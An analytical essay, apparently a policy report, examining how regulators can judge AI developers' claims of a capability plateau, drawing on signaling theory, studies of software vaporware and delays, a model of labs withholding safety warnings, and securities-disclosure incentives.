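CSET focuses mainly on intentions, but a plateau claim is about a fact. Building a costly test facility shows that a company is serious about testing, but the facility costs the same whether or not progress has slowed. Some of these signals would still work with a small change. For example, a developer could agree in advance to stricter rules if any model it trains in the next two years passes a certain score. That promise would be a small burden if the plateau were real and a large one if it weren't. Chip accounting is also most burdensome for a company secretly training something larger. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread signals when they lack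 the context to assess a technology.

Honest developers may not back their claims with costly signals. In a laboratory experiment, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders communicate with free messages, by burning money, or both. Senders preferred the free messages. Communication through these messages tended to break down only when the senders' interests moved further from the receivers', and some senders then burned money to make their words more credible. The model that best fitted the results assumed that people bear a cost when they lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) developed this idea as a middle ground between cheap talk and proof. So a developer that offers only words may be lying, or it may simply expect people to believe it.

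Strong signals may also be too risky for a truthful company to send. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, notes that an expensive signal might be incompatible with competitive success. If a developer that is 80 percent sure of a plateau gave up its chips, it would have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, which could put it out of business. Rosenstock also raises the concern that people will game a signal once they know how it is rewarded. If regulators began to reward cancelled orders, some companies would place orders just to cancel them.

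### Showing the evidence, or not

Instead of making a sacrifice, a developer could show its test results. This would be verifiable disclosure, which is evidence that the sender may withhold but cannot fake. Economists have long argued that withholding such evidence should backfire. In the model in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981), buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavorable. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

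Suppose that every developer wants to look slow and can prove its true pace on the scale used above. If the regulator assumed that developers that showed no proof were average, at 0.5, those below 0.5 would gain by showing it. The rest would then lie between 0.5 and 1 and average 0.75, so those below 0.75 would show proof too. The average of the remaining developers would rise to 0.875, and the process would continue until only the very fastest had nothing to gain by showing proof. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked perfectly, regulators would not need disclosure rules, because they could infer that a developer that claimed a plateau without showing evidence was among the fastest.

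One reason it may not work, which Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985, is that the evidence might not exist. Suppose each developer has proof of its pace with probability p and cannot show that it lacks proof. Fast developers can then hide among those with nothing to show. Developers with proof will show it only if their pace is below the pace the regulator assumes for silent developers, which in equilibrium is (1 − √(1 − p))/p. If half of developers have proof, the assumed pace is about 0.59, even for a silent developer whose true pace is 0.95. If 90 percent have proof, the assumed pace is still only 0.76.

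A developer's silence about evidence for or against a plateau is hard to interpret, because the developer may not have any good evidence. Such evidence is expensive to produce, since the developer has to train a model large enough to test the trend and then try hard to elicit the model's full ability. The developer can also avoid unwelcome evidence by not running the test. A regulator could interpret the silence much more easily if it knew which tests the developer had run, even without the results.

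Robert Verrecchia had given another reason in 1983: disclosure itself may harm a firm. The harm from giving rivals useful information is called a proprietary cost. Suppose that showing proof hurts a developer as much as a rise of 0.1 in the regulator's estimate would. Developers above 0.8 then keep quiet, and the regulator puts them at 0.9. If the harm equals a rise of 0.3, developers above 0.4 keep quiet, and the regulator puts them at 0.7. At 0.5, no developer shows proof.

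Evidence of failure can be as valuable to a rival as evidence of success. A company that has spent a billion dollars discovering that a training method no longer works would save its competitors that expense by publishing the details. So a truthful developer may have a good reason to withhold the results that would prove its plateau claim, but a lying developer can give the same reason. If the regulator offers to look at the results in confidence and can keep them from rivals, that excuse largely disappears, and a refusal becomes more suspicious.

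### Several audiences

Unraveling also requires everyone to agree on which news is good, but news that pleases a regulator may alarm investors. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest. Its model has two possible states of the world and a speaker who cares how both audiences respond.

Suppose a developer always wants the regulator to believe progress is slow and investors to believe it is fast. Neither should trust what it tells them in private. But suppose it must make one public claim to both, and lighter rules are worth 4 units to it. If progress is slow, enthusiastic investors are worth 3 units, so it says "slow". If progress is fast, it can put the extra money to better use, so enthusiastic investors are worth 6 units and it says "fast". The public claim is true in both cases. Farrell and Gibbons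 call this mutual discipline.

Audiences that tempt a developer in opposite directions make its claim believable only if the stakes change with the truth, in the right direction and by enough. If investors' enthusiasm were worth 6 units whether or not progress was fast, the developer would always say "fast", and neither audience would learn anything. It is an open question whether the stakes change in the required way for AI companies, because a company whose research has stalled might need investors' enthusiasm more than a successful one does.

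Adding a second audience can also stop a speaker from being honest with the first. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that could be candid with investors alone but would always try to discourage a rival from entering its market. The firm's public statements can inform both audiences if investors matter more to it, but neither if the rival does. For the same reason, a developer might tell a regulator things in private that it would not say honestly with competitors listening. But a private meeting also removes the discipline of having investors listen, so neither setting is always better for the regulator.

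Sometimes a speaker does best by staying vague. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who will promote one of two employees and wants to keep both. If the boss doesn't reveal the choice, both may stay in the hope of being promoted. A developer is in a similar position if investors keep paying, and regulators keep waiting, as long as neither is sure how fast AI is progressing. A clear statement could lead investors to stop paying or regulators to stop waiting. Pichai's mixed forecast in 2024 let investors hope for fast progress and regulators hope for a slowdown, whether or not he intended this.

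In their two-state model, Farrell and Gibbons found that a speaker with reason to be honest to each audience in private will also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, extended the game to three states and found cases in which the speaker can inform both audiences privately but cannot be credible in public. The pace of AI progress has many more than two possible values, so the two-state result may not apply to developers' claims about it.

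A firm that proves a claim, like one that merely states it, has to consider how different audiences will react. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) summarizes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a firm can show verifiable information to the capital market, but a rival may respond in a way that hurts the firm. Some firms therefore stay silent even though their information differs, so outsiders can't treat silence as simply bad news.

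So a regulator judging a plateau claim needs some idea of whom the developer is trying to please. The table is a rough guide.

| Audience | Overstating progress pays when | Understating progress pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | They expect new capabilities to bring growth | They worry about spending and would welcome a cheaper method |
| Rivals | A long lead would persuade them to give up | A short lead would provoke them to speed up |
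| Regulators | The developer wants public money, or rules that smaller rivals can't afford | The developer wants lighter or later rules |
| Recruits | They want to join the company that is ahead | They want to work on new ideas instead of scaling up old ones |
| Customers | They choose a supplier for what its next models will do | They fear building on a product that will soon be out of date |

Investors usually push developers toward overstatement, but not always. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested in September that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A start-up that cannot afford such a race, like Sutskever's, gains if investors think the race no longer matters.

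Which message deserves attention depends on the direction of the developer's bias. A developer about to raise money on the promise of rapid progress is in the mirror-image case from *Noisy talk*, where "slow" is the informative message. If it admits to a broad plateau, regulators should take the admission seriously. They should give the same statement much less weight when it comes from a company lobbying against a bill.

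A regulator often won't know which motive is stronger, and this can make claims more informative. Suppose the bias is 0.1 but is equally likely to point up or down, whatever the true pace. By symmetry, the regulator's two responses average 0.5. Developers that want to look slower then say "slow" when the true pace is below 0.6, while those that want to look faster say it only below 0.4. The regulator should prepare for 0.26 on hearing "slow" and 0.74 on hearing "fast". Both words are equally informative, and the regulator makes smaller errors on average than when it knew that the developer wanted to look slow. Even a bias of 0.3, which would make claims useless if the regulator knew its direction, gives estimates of 0.34 and 0.66. This benefit depends on the odds being roughly even, and claims lose much of their value if most companies are biased in the same direction.

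### When a warning also reveals progress

Even a true and useful statement can be risky for the company that makes it, because rivals can act on it. When Anthropic revealed the security flaws that Claude Mythos had found, it alerted defenders to work they needed to do, but it also showed competitors that it had built a model capable of finding those flaws. Altman described the announcement as "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records can't show whether it changed OpenAI's plans, but competitors do react to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it had begun a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

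Ding's model has two laboratories, A and B. A has run a safety evaluation, which may have produced proof of a dangerous capability. A also knows whether its research is far advanced. If A publishes the proof, outside defenders can protect the systems at risk, but B also sees it and decides whether to keep to its schedule or speed up. The proof doesn't directly reveal A's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so B takes it as a hint that A is ahead.

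Proof of danger makes it riskier for B to rush, but the hint that A is ahead makes it more valuable for B to catch up. When A has a lead to protect, it loses more if B tries to catch up. Advanced laboratories therefore withhold true warnings more often than others do.

In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those without one. B gains by speeding up only if it thinks A is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. Publishing is worth 4 units to A, before the cost of preparing the report, which varies from 0 to 12. If B speeds up, A loses 3 units if it is advanced and 1 unit if it is less advanced. Among laboratories with a dangerous finding, 18 percent of advanced ones and 28 percent of less advanced ones publish it. B speeds up after about 61 percent of these warnings. If B sped up after every warning, so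 few advanced laboratories would publish that a warning would no longer be good evidence that A is advanced, and B would no longer gain by speeding up.

Rewarding warnings can raise the risk of an accident. If a subsidy raises the value of publishing from 4 units to 7, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others publish their findings, but B now speeds up every time. Compared with having no warnings, warnings slightly reduce the risk of an accident at 4 units but increase it at 7. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see little sign of the problem, since the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory rises only from 60 to 61 percent.

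A confidential channel works much better in the example. Suppose that publishing is again worth 4 units, but A can also report to a smaller group of defenders without B knowing. Advanced laboratories can then report without prompting B to speed up. B speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, more than 31 percent of both kinds of laboratory report their findings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it does without the channel.

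Ding's model concerns hazards, not plateaus, and several of its assumptions would have to change before it could describe a plateau claim:

- The warning is verifiable. A plateau claim usually isn't, and it is harder to prove that nobody could have got more out of a model than to demonstrate something the model did.
- A dangerous finding suggests that the laboratory is ahead. Evidence of a plateau would suggest that a method has stopped working, so a rival might relax or move its money elsewhere.
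- Advanced laboratories lose most when a warning provokes pursuit. If a plateau claim calms rivals, the same laboratories may be the ones most tempted to make it.
- Defenders respond to a warning by reducing the danger. A regulator that believes a plateau claim may relax its oversight, which could increase the danger.

The last change matters most for policy. Ding proves that if a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings make accidents less likely overall, because the laboratory would not accept the drawbacks of publishing unless the warning lowered that risk. No similar result holds for a plateau claim whose reward is lighter regulation.

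The model does show that a regulator can learn little from an absence of warnings, though some might take it as a sign that progress has slowed. With Ding's figures and a value of publishing of 4 units, an outsider would first put the chance of a dangerous finding at 20 percent, and should lower it only to about 16 percent if no warning came. The chance that the laboratory is advanced would fall from 22 percent to 20 percent.

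### Reputation

Developers deal with regulators repeatedly, which gives them a reason to protect their credibility. Suppose a false plateau claim gains a company 10 units now, but the company would lose 2 units every year from next year on if the regulator stopped trusting it. If the company values each year at 90 percent of the year before, the lost trust adds up to 18 units, more than the company gained by lying. But if the regulator has only a 50 percent chance of finding out, the expected loss is 9 units, so the company still expects to gain from lying.

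*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a patient firm that announces its plans to one customer after another. Each customer can see whether the firm kept its word in the past, but doesn't know whether it is always honest or only when honesty benefits it. The firm can do well by building a reputation for honesty, provided that customers think it might sometimes have only one course of action available. Otherwise, they may take an attractive promise as a sign that the firm is dishonest, and then even an honest firm will avoid making it.

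Something similar could happen with plateau claims. If officials assume that only a company trying to escape regulation would claim a plateau, a company that has actually reached one may say nothing. Officials can avoid this by accepting that methods sometimes stop working and judging each claim on its evidence.

Reputation works best when the people who rely on a promise can see whether the speaker kept it. Fudenberg and colleagues mention First Boston, an investment bank that broke a promise of high bonuses in the early 1990s and lost many important employees to Merrill Lynch. The employees knew what the bank had promised and what it had paid. AI researchers can similarly compare their employer's public claims with the models they use at work. A regulator usually can't, and if it never sees the internal models, a developer can keep a good reputation it doesn't deserve.

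Many plateau claims are also too vague to put a developer's reputation at much risk. And a sincere forecast can be wrong, just as a software company can sincerely promise a product that it never releases. If regulators punish every mistaken forecast as a lie, developers will make their forecasts even vaguer.

Reputation does least to deter lying when a single decision matters more than all the later ones. A company that expects to pull far ahead of its competitors within a year may care little about what regulators will think of it in five years. It could tell the truth about small matters for years, giving officials good reason to trust it, and then lie about the model that matters most.

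## What do studies of product preannouncements show?

A preannouncement is a firm's public statement about a product that is not yet available, and software companies have long made them. People call a product vaporware if it arrives much later than promised or never arrives, whether or not the firm meant to mislead anyone. As with a plateau claim, the firm knows more about its own research than its audience does. But preannouncements are much easier to study, because they usually include a release date, and anyone can check after that date whether the product is on sale.

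### How late software was

In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied 123 software products from 1985 to 1995 whose makers had announced them in advance. The products came out 3.5 months late on average, and about 47 percent were more than three months late. The length of a product's delay had almost no linear relationship with how far ahead the company had announced it (a correlation of 0.02).

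Programs announced early missed their release dates by no more than programs announced late, which the researchers read as a sign of strategy. A company that announces a program two years before release has to guess at many more problems than one that announces it two months before, so if delays came from honest mistakes, the early announcements should have missed by more. The lack of a difference suggests that some companies knew their dates were wrong.

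With 123 products and the usual margin of error, the true correlation is probably between about −0.16 and 0.20, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship. But honest mistakes can also produce a correlation near zero. A company that announces a product two years ahead may add some slack to its date, while one that expects to ship next month may not. Many problems also turn up in the last weeks of testing, and these cause the same delay however early the company announced the program. Companies may also announce early only when a project looks simple.

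Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004), also describe the 123 products as "key", so the sample may not represent ordinary software. Researchers can measure a delay only if the product is eventually released, which leaves out the worst vaporware. If companies had announced many of the abandoned products unusually early, including them might have revealed the relationship that the study did not find. Wu and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects in which developers cancelled more than 30 percent before completion. About 84 percent did not finish on time, on budget and with all their features. Because overoptimism was so common, it is hard to treat lateness alone as evidence of deceit.

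Wu and colleagues instead surveyed the firms. They sent questionnaires to 1,252 senior marketing executives in computer hardware, software and telecommunications, and used 113 replies, each about the firm's most recent preannouncement. About 70 percent of the products were late. The late ones missed their dates by 9.3 weeks on average, well under the 3.5 months in the older software sample, though one was a year late. The managers were reporting on themselves, and those with embarrassing delays may not have replied.

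The survey gives some support to both the strategic and the innocent explanation. Products were later when the firm had announced them to respond to or forestall a competitor. Boeing, for instance, announced a stretched 747 in response to Airbus's plans for a 555-seat airliner, then dropped it for a faster, smaller plane, which it also put on hold. But more innovative products were later too. The clearest result was that firms whose departments worked well together were more punctual. There was weaker evidence that firms kept their dates better when they dominated their market or had partners who could punish them for being late.

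In the survey, new products that would replace one the firm already sold were later than others. Wu and colleagues had expected firms to hurry with these products, because customers stop buying the old product while they wait for the new one. Osborne Computer went bankrupt after announcing its next machine too early. Wu and colleagues suggest that managers become afraid as the date approaches and come to prefer a product that already makes money. IBM held back its own new type of processor and fell behind other computer makers.

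### When exaggeration pays

In 1983, the economist Franklin Fisher and two co-authors argued that firms gain nothing by lying about future products. They were defending IBM, which the US government had accused of announcing its System/360 computers too early to hurt competitors. They expected broken promises to "lead quickly to a loss of credibility and sales", so they considered deliberate falsehood highly improbable. Honest announcements, they argued, could only help customers and competition.

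Bayus, Jain and Rao built a model in which a firm sometimes benefits from lying about a release date. The firm announces a date in the hope that a rival will give up on a competing product, and it incurs a penalty if the date turns out to be false. In the model, firms with intermediate development costs exaggerate, while those with high or very low costs are accurate.

As a simplified example, suppose the rival stays out of the market if it expects the firm's product within six months. Keeping the rival out is worth 10 units to the firm, and the firm loses 2 units for each month it delivers past the promised date. A firm with very low costs can finish in five months, so it has no need to lie. A firm with intermediate costs needs nine months. If it promises six, it loses 6 units for being three months late but gains 10, so it lies. A firm with high costs needs fifteen months and would lose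 18 units by making the same promise, so it admits that it is slow. Lying works only if enough of the firms that promise six months can deliver, since otherwise the rival would ignore them all.

Bayus, Jain and Rao found in their software data that long delays were less common among larger firms. This fits the model if large firms can develop software more cheaply. But it doesn't confirm the model's more surprising prediction, that the firms with the highest costs are also honest. Long delays may also be less common among large firms because they manage projects better, or because they worry more about antitrust lawsuits, as Wu and colleagues suggest.

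Another weakness is that the model assumes a penalty for lying. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) makes this criticism and derives the penalty from the firm's reputation instead. In its model, customers can buy an existing product now or wait for the firm's new one, but not both. The firm knows whether its new product will be good or poor, and it wants customers to wait either way. If it made only one announcement, that announcement would be cheap talk and customers would learn nothing from it.

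Choi and colleagues therefore model a firm that develops two products in turn. Firms differ in research ability, meaning the probability that any given product will be good. Once the first product is out, customers can see whether the firm told the truth about it, and they use this to judge whether to wait for the second. An able firm will probably have a good second product, so it has more to gain from keeping customers' trust. As a result, firms above a certain level of ability admit it when their first product is poor, while less able firms always promise a good one. Customers learn nothing from announcements about the second product, because the firm has no later product for which it needs their trust.

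A numerical example shows how much customers can learn from an announcement. Suppose that ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the number of customers who wait rises linearly with the chance that the product is good. A good product earns twice as much per waiting customer as a poor one, and profits from the second product count for 86 percent as much as those from the first. The cut-off is then 0.5. Without an announcement, customers would put the chance of a good product at 50 percent. If the firm promises a good one, their estimate rises only to 57 percent, because half of all firms would make that promise regardless. If the firm admits to a poor one, customers believe it completely.

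Honesty greatly improves a firm's reputation here. Customers who catch a firm in a lie estimate its ability at 0.22. They give an estimate of 0.67 to a firm that admitted its product was poor, the same as to one that promised a good product and delivered it.

Fisher's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. Some firms lie in this model, but customers are still better off on average than if the government banned preannouncements, because they discount what they hear. The benefit is less certain when one customer's choice affects others. *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) considers products that are worth more to each user if other people use them too. A firm that persuades customers to wait then also stops its rival from building a user base. This seems to happen in practice. Choi and colleagues cite a study of the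 1990s contest between two video disc formats, in which the announcement of DIVX slowed the spread of DVDs.

Like those customers, a regulator makes decisions that affect many people who never heard the claim. Even if it discounts claims sensibly and makes better decisions on average, the public suffers most of the harm from its mistakes.

Preannouncements also reach competitors. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) considers an established firm and a possible competitor, neither of which knows whether a new kind of product will sell. Each has made a private forecast. If the established firm announces that it will develop the product, the competitor is discouraged to learn that it will face opposition, but encouraged to learn that the established firm probably thinks the product will sell.

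The balance depends on how well the established firm forecasts. If it forecasts badly, its announcement reveals little about the market and mostly deters the competitor, so it may announce a product it does not intend to develop. If it forecasts well, it does better to develop the product in silence and leave the competitor pessimistic about the market. Ofek and Turut call this suddenware. But a firm that forecasts well will announce its plans truthfully if it gains enough from customers who decide to wait. Unlike in the other two models, this honesty does not depend on later punishment for lying.

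### What missing a date costs

Investors punish firms for delaying products. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, examined the share prices of 101 firms around the day news came out that a product would miss its promised date. Adjusted for market movements, the firms' value fell by an average of 5.25 percent, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars.

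Delays also hurt firms' profitability. *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance*, which covers 450 firms, found that the typical firm's return on assets fell by 2.70 to 3.44 percent more than expected over the three years around the announcement of a delay. Georgia Tech, where Singhal works, reported that delays hurt firms at every stage of development and that software, hardware and drug companies were especially vulnerable.

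These losses are often larger than a firm would risk for a few weeks of customers' patience, which supports Fisher's view. But they are not a penalty for lying, because a late product loses sales, and the firm's shares would fall for that reason even if everyone was sure it had made an honest mistake. The studies also can't show what a firm gained in the meantime. If a false date kept a strong competitor out of the market, the firm might have gained more than it lost from a 5 percent fall in its share price.

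The penalty for vaporware may have grown since these studies. Mukherjee argues in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* that customers and the media now watch firms so closely that vaporware has become damaging to them. This is plausible for widely anticipated products, but close attention helps only when outsiders can see whether the firm kept its promise.

Investors are poor judges of a new product when a firm first announces it. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) describes a study of 208 vehicles that carmakers preannounced between 2001 and 2014. Investors' first reactions correctly predicted a vehicle's performance only 48 to 55 percent of the time, about the same as a coin toss. According to AMA's *Scholarly Insights* (2017), the reactions were more reliable when the announcement was detailed and truthful, the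 brand had a good reputation and the product was only a small advance on earlier ones. Claims about the future of AI research usually give little detail and concern something far less certain than a new car model, so a regulator should not treat a calm or falling stock market as confirmation of a plateau claim.

### Judge Sporkin and Microsoft

The best-known official dispute over vaporware took place in 1995. The US government had sued Microsoft over how it licensed its software to computer makers. Microsoft then had well over 70 percent of the market for personal computer operating systems. The two sides agreed to settle, and federal judge Stanley Sporkin had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest.

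Vaporware was not part of the lawsuit, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* mentions an earlier Federal Trade Commission investigation that involved it. According to Microsoft, whose account the government did not confirm, the commission had considered whether the company announced a nonexistent operating system to stop computer makers from choosing a competitor's. The commissioners split two to two on the case as a whole and took no action.

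Sporkin asked the government to explain the law on vaporware. The U.S. Department of Justice replied in its *Memorandum of the United States of America* that a preannouncement breaks antitrust law only if the firm knows it is false and it helps the firm gain, keep or use market power. Wanting to take sales from a competitor is not enough, because every competitor wants that. The department knew of no case in which a court had found that a false preannouncement affected the market enough to break antitrust law.

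Sporkin refused to approve the settlement. He wrote that Microsoft could unfairly keep its position with "aggressive preannouncements of new products" whenever a competitor introduced a product that might be better. An appeals court reversed his decision later that year.

Sporkin was right about the danger, but the government's standard is hard to meet. Wu and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell a deliberate delay from an innocent one without internal emails or records of meetings. Complex projects run late for many reasons, and a firm that answers a competitor's announcement with its own may sincerely intend to deliver.

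An AI regulator has an easier task than a court in one respect. A court has to establish that a firm lied before punishing it, but a regulator deciding whether to test models less often only needs to know whether progress has really slowed. It can decline to act on an unsupported plateau claim without accusing anyone of dishonesty. If it tests less often because of a claim that turns out to be wrong, the public faces the same risk whether or not the developer believed the claim.

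### From promising more to promising less

Some of this research applies to AI companies, because they preannounce products too. Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic never released, was vaporware, though the term here doesn't imply that the company meant to deceive anyone. But a missing product is weak evidence of a plateau. The firms in Wu and colleagues' survey were late partly because they had rushed to respond to a competitor, coordinated badly or wanted to protect an older product.

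A plateau claim differs from a preannouncement, in which a firm promises more than it now offers, usually by a certain date. If that date passes and there is no product, outsiders can see that the firm did not keep its promise. With a plateau claim, the firm promises less and often gives no date. If the claim is false, the proof may be an internal model that no outsider has seen.

So regulators can't use the 47 percent figure to estimate how often plateau claims are false. The software companies erred by promising too much, and AI developers with the same optimism would announce too few plateaus. When a developer announces a broad plateau, a regulator can therefore mostly rule out ordinary overconfidence. The developer may be right, may have given up on a method too soon, or may want something from its listeners.

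The market may even reward a developer whose plateau claim proves wrong. Investors sell shares when a product is late because they expect lower profits. If a developer says that progress has stalled and then releases a much better model, investors will probably expect higher profits, and customers will be pleased. The losers are the people whom stricter rules would have protected, and they may never connect their loss with the claim.

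The effect on reputation is also reversed. In Choi and colleagues' model, customers avoid a firm caught lying because it is worse at research than it pretended. Exposing a false plateau claim reveals that the developer is better at research than it pretended, so customers may think more of it, even though regulators trust it less. The advice drawn from the model, to put more trust in more capable firms, could be backwards for plateau claims, because the developer whose internal models are improving fastest has the most to hide.

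The idea that exaggeration is most tempting in the middle might apply to AI developers, though only by analogy. A developer whose progress has stopped can simply say so. One that has made an enormous advance may find it hard to hide, since its staff will talk and its products will improve. The temptation to claim a plateau falsely may be greatest for a developer with a moderate advance that it could plausibly conceal for a year. This assumes that large lies are more likely to be discovered than small ones, which seems reasonable, but the software data can't establish it for AI.

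Ofek and Turut's suddenware needs the least adjustment, because it already involves a firm that gains when others are pessimistic. A developer that had found a promising training method could say nothing, or go further and claim publicly that the field was running out of ideas. Competitors might then spend their money elsewhere. The model shows when this would be profitable, but it doesn't measure how often firms do it. A developer would also find it hard to keep up the pretense while hiring specialists in the method and buying chips to use it.

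Developers could make their plateau claims more like preannouncements by adding a measure and a date. For instance, a developer could predict that before July 2027 none of its models, released or internal, would gain more than five points on a particular capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Officials could then record which predictions came true, much as Bayus and his co-authors did for release dates. But they would need access to the internal models, because a developer could otherwise appear to be right by not releasing anything.

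## Are statements to investors more reliable than interviews and posts?

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its business in writing, and it can owe investors large damages if the description misleads them. Anthropic took on this risk on October 26, 2026, when it filed a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Until then, regulators mostly had to judge its progress from interviews, essays and posts. A claim of rising capability is more believable in a filing than in an interview, but the law adds much less credibility to a modest claim.

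### What a false filing costs

The SEC doesn't check that a filing is true. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, the part of the filing that investors read. The main pressure to be truthful is the threat of lawsuits. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that readers needed. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares, who escape liability only by showing that they investigated carefully.

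Suppose a company sells 500 million shares at $80, and the price drops to $60 when investors learn that the filing was wrong. The buyers can claim their $10 billion loss from the company, minus any part that the company proves had another cause.

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, also covers interviews, podcasts and posts that could mislead investors. But investors who sue under this rule must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, which is hard to do from outside the company. Courts also dismiss claims over "puffery", praise or optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Altman's "There is no wall" would probably count as puffery, while a statement that a particular model had gained 12 points on a particular test would not.

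In 1995 Congress gave forecasts extra protection by creating a "safe harbor" that shields public companies from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements. A company is protected if it gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. *The Forward-looking Disclosures of Corporate Managers* (Gropp, Karapandza and Opferkuch, 2016) reproduces a Microsoft disclaimer that lists words such as "believe", "expect" and "may" as signs of a forward-looking statement.

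Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor, so a prediction about next year's models was legally riskier in Anthropic's prospectus than it would be in a later annual report. Even in a first offering, courts may excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings. The Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, though the opinion can still mislead if the company hides facts that undermine it.

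Section 11 exposes companies to far more liability for overstating their progress than for understating it. If the company in the example had understated its progress and its shares had risen from $80 to $110, the buyers would have had no loss to recover. Lawyers who draft a prospectus therefore have much more reason to cut optimistic claims about progress than pessimistic ones. Securities law also limits promotion during an offering, so an executive who suddenly stops talking about rapid progress may just be following legal advice.

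SEC rules push companies to admit a plateau by requiring them to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. A developer would probably have to tell investors if it knew that its models had stopped improving and expected its revenue to suffer. A prospectus with no such disclosure is therefore some evidence that management doesn't believe in a broad plateau. It is very weak evidence about pre-training alone, because gains from one method can stop without reducing a company's revenue.

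### Do managers hurry bad news or sit on it?

For most investors in AI companies, a plateau would be bad news. Accounting researchers have long disagreed about how promptly managers disclose bad news. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), Douglas Skinner studied a random sample of 93 firms on the Nasdaq exchange from 1981 to 1990. Managers warned investors beforehand of about 25 percent of large quarterly earnings disappointments, but gave advance notice of less than 10 percent of other results.

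Skinner argued that managers gave these warnings because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Everyone who buys shares at an inflated price is a possible plaintiff, so a company that discloses bad news sooner will face fewer of them. The form of the warnings also fits this explanation, since managers tended to give good news as a figure or range for the year's earnings, but bad news as a general remark about the current quarter.

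S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009), that managers on average delay bad news. They couldn't observe when managers learned something, so they inferred delays from how share prices moved around dividend changes and earnings forecasts. Suppose a piece of news is worth $5 a share. If the news is good and managers let $3 of it leak out early, the price will rise by only $2 on the day of the announcement. If the news is bad and they keep it to themselves, the price will fall by the full $5. They found that prices did move more on bad news than on good news.

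The method is indirect. Prices may fall more after dividend cuts than they rise after dividend increases simply because the bad news behind cuts is bigger than the good news behind increases. But the difference was smaller among firms at high risk of lawsuits, as Skinner's explanation would predict.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different delays. Skinner asked whether managers spoke before the scheduled results, while Kothari and his co-authors asked whether managers had been withholding bad news before they spoke. A manager might learn in January that sales are poor, hope through March for a large order, and warn investors a week before the results come out in April. She would count as prompt in Skinner's data, but as having withheld bad news for three months in the later study. Even in Skinner's sample, managers gave no warning of about three quarters of the large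 disappointments.

The manager speaks up because the April results will expose her anyway. Nothing similar forces a developer to reveal a research plateau. No law sets a date for announcing whether the latest training run beat the trend, and revenue can keep growing for a long time as more customers adopt existing models. A regulator should therefore expect developers to be slow to tell investors about a plateau, and not treat a few quarters without such news as proof of continued progress. If a company tells investors plainly that its models have stopped improving, it is probably telling the truth, and may have known for some time.

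### Forecasts that are hard to check

Managers bias their forecasts more when they are less likely to be caught. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2005) showed this by comparing American managers' earnings forecasts with what their firms later earned. Managers' motives for bias, such as plans to trade their own shares, predicted the errors in their forecasts much better at firms whose earnings were hard to predict, where investors would struggle to tell a dishonest forecast from an unlucky one.

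Some of these managers' forecasts were too low. Forecasts tended to be more pessimistic in industries with few competitors, where high profits might attract new ones. An AI developer could have the same motive for telling investors that progress is slow. Rogers and Stocken also found that share prices reacted as if investors allowed for predictable bias in good news but not in bad news. Regulators could easily make the same mistake, because a company that admits disappointment sounds honest. AI capability is also much harder to check than earnings, which eventually appear in audited accounts.

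Gropp and colleagues give a more hopeful account of why forward-looking statements can be credible. In their model, a manager repeatedly needs money from new investors and can claim that a project is good. Some managers are always honest, while others lie when it benefits them. If making a claim has a downside, such as legal risk, no manager will make one that investors would ignore. Managers whose firms are profitable or hard for outsiders to assess may have reason to stay accurate, because they will need investors' trust again.

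The researchers tested the model by counting forward-looking statements in companies' annual reports. Among firms without a credit rating, which are harder to assess, the more profitable ones and those that needed more outside money made more of these statements. That fits the model, but the researchers didn't check whether the statements came true. The model also covers only optimistic claims, so it gives more reason to believe a developer that reports progress in a filing than one that reports a plateau.

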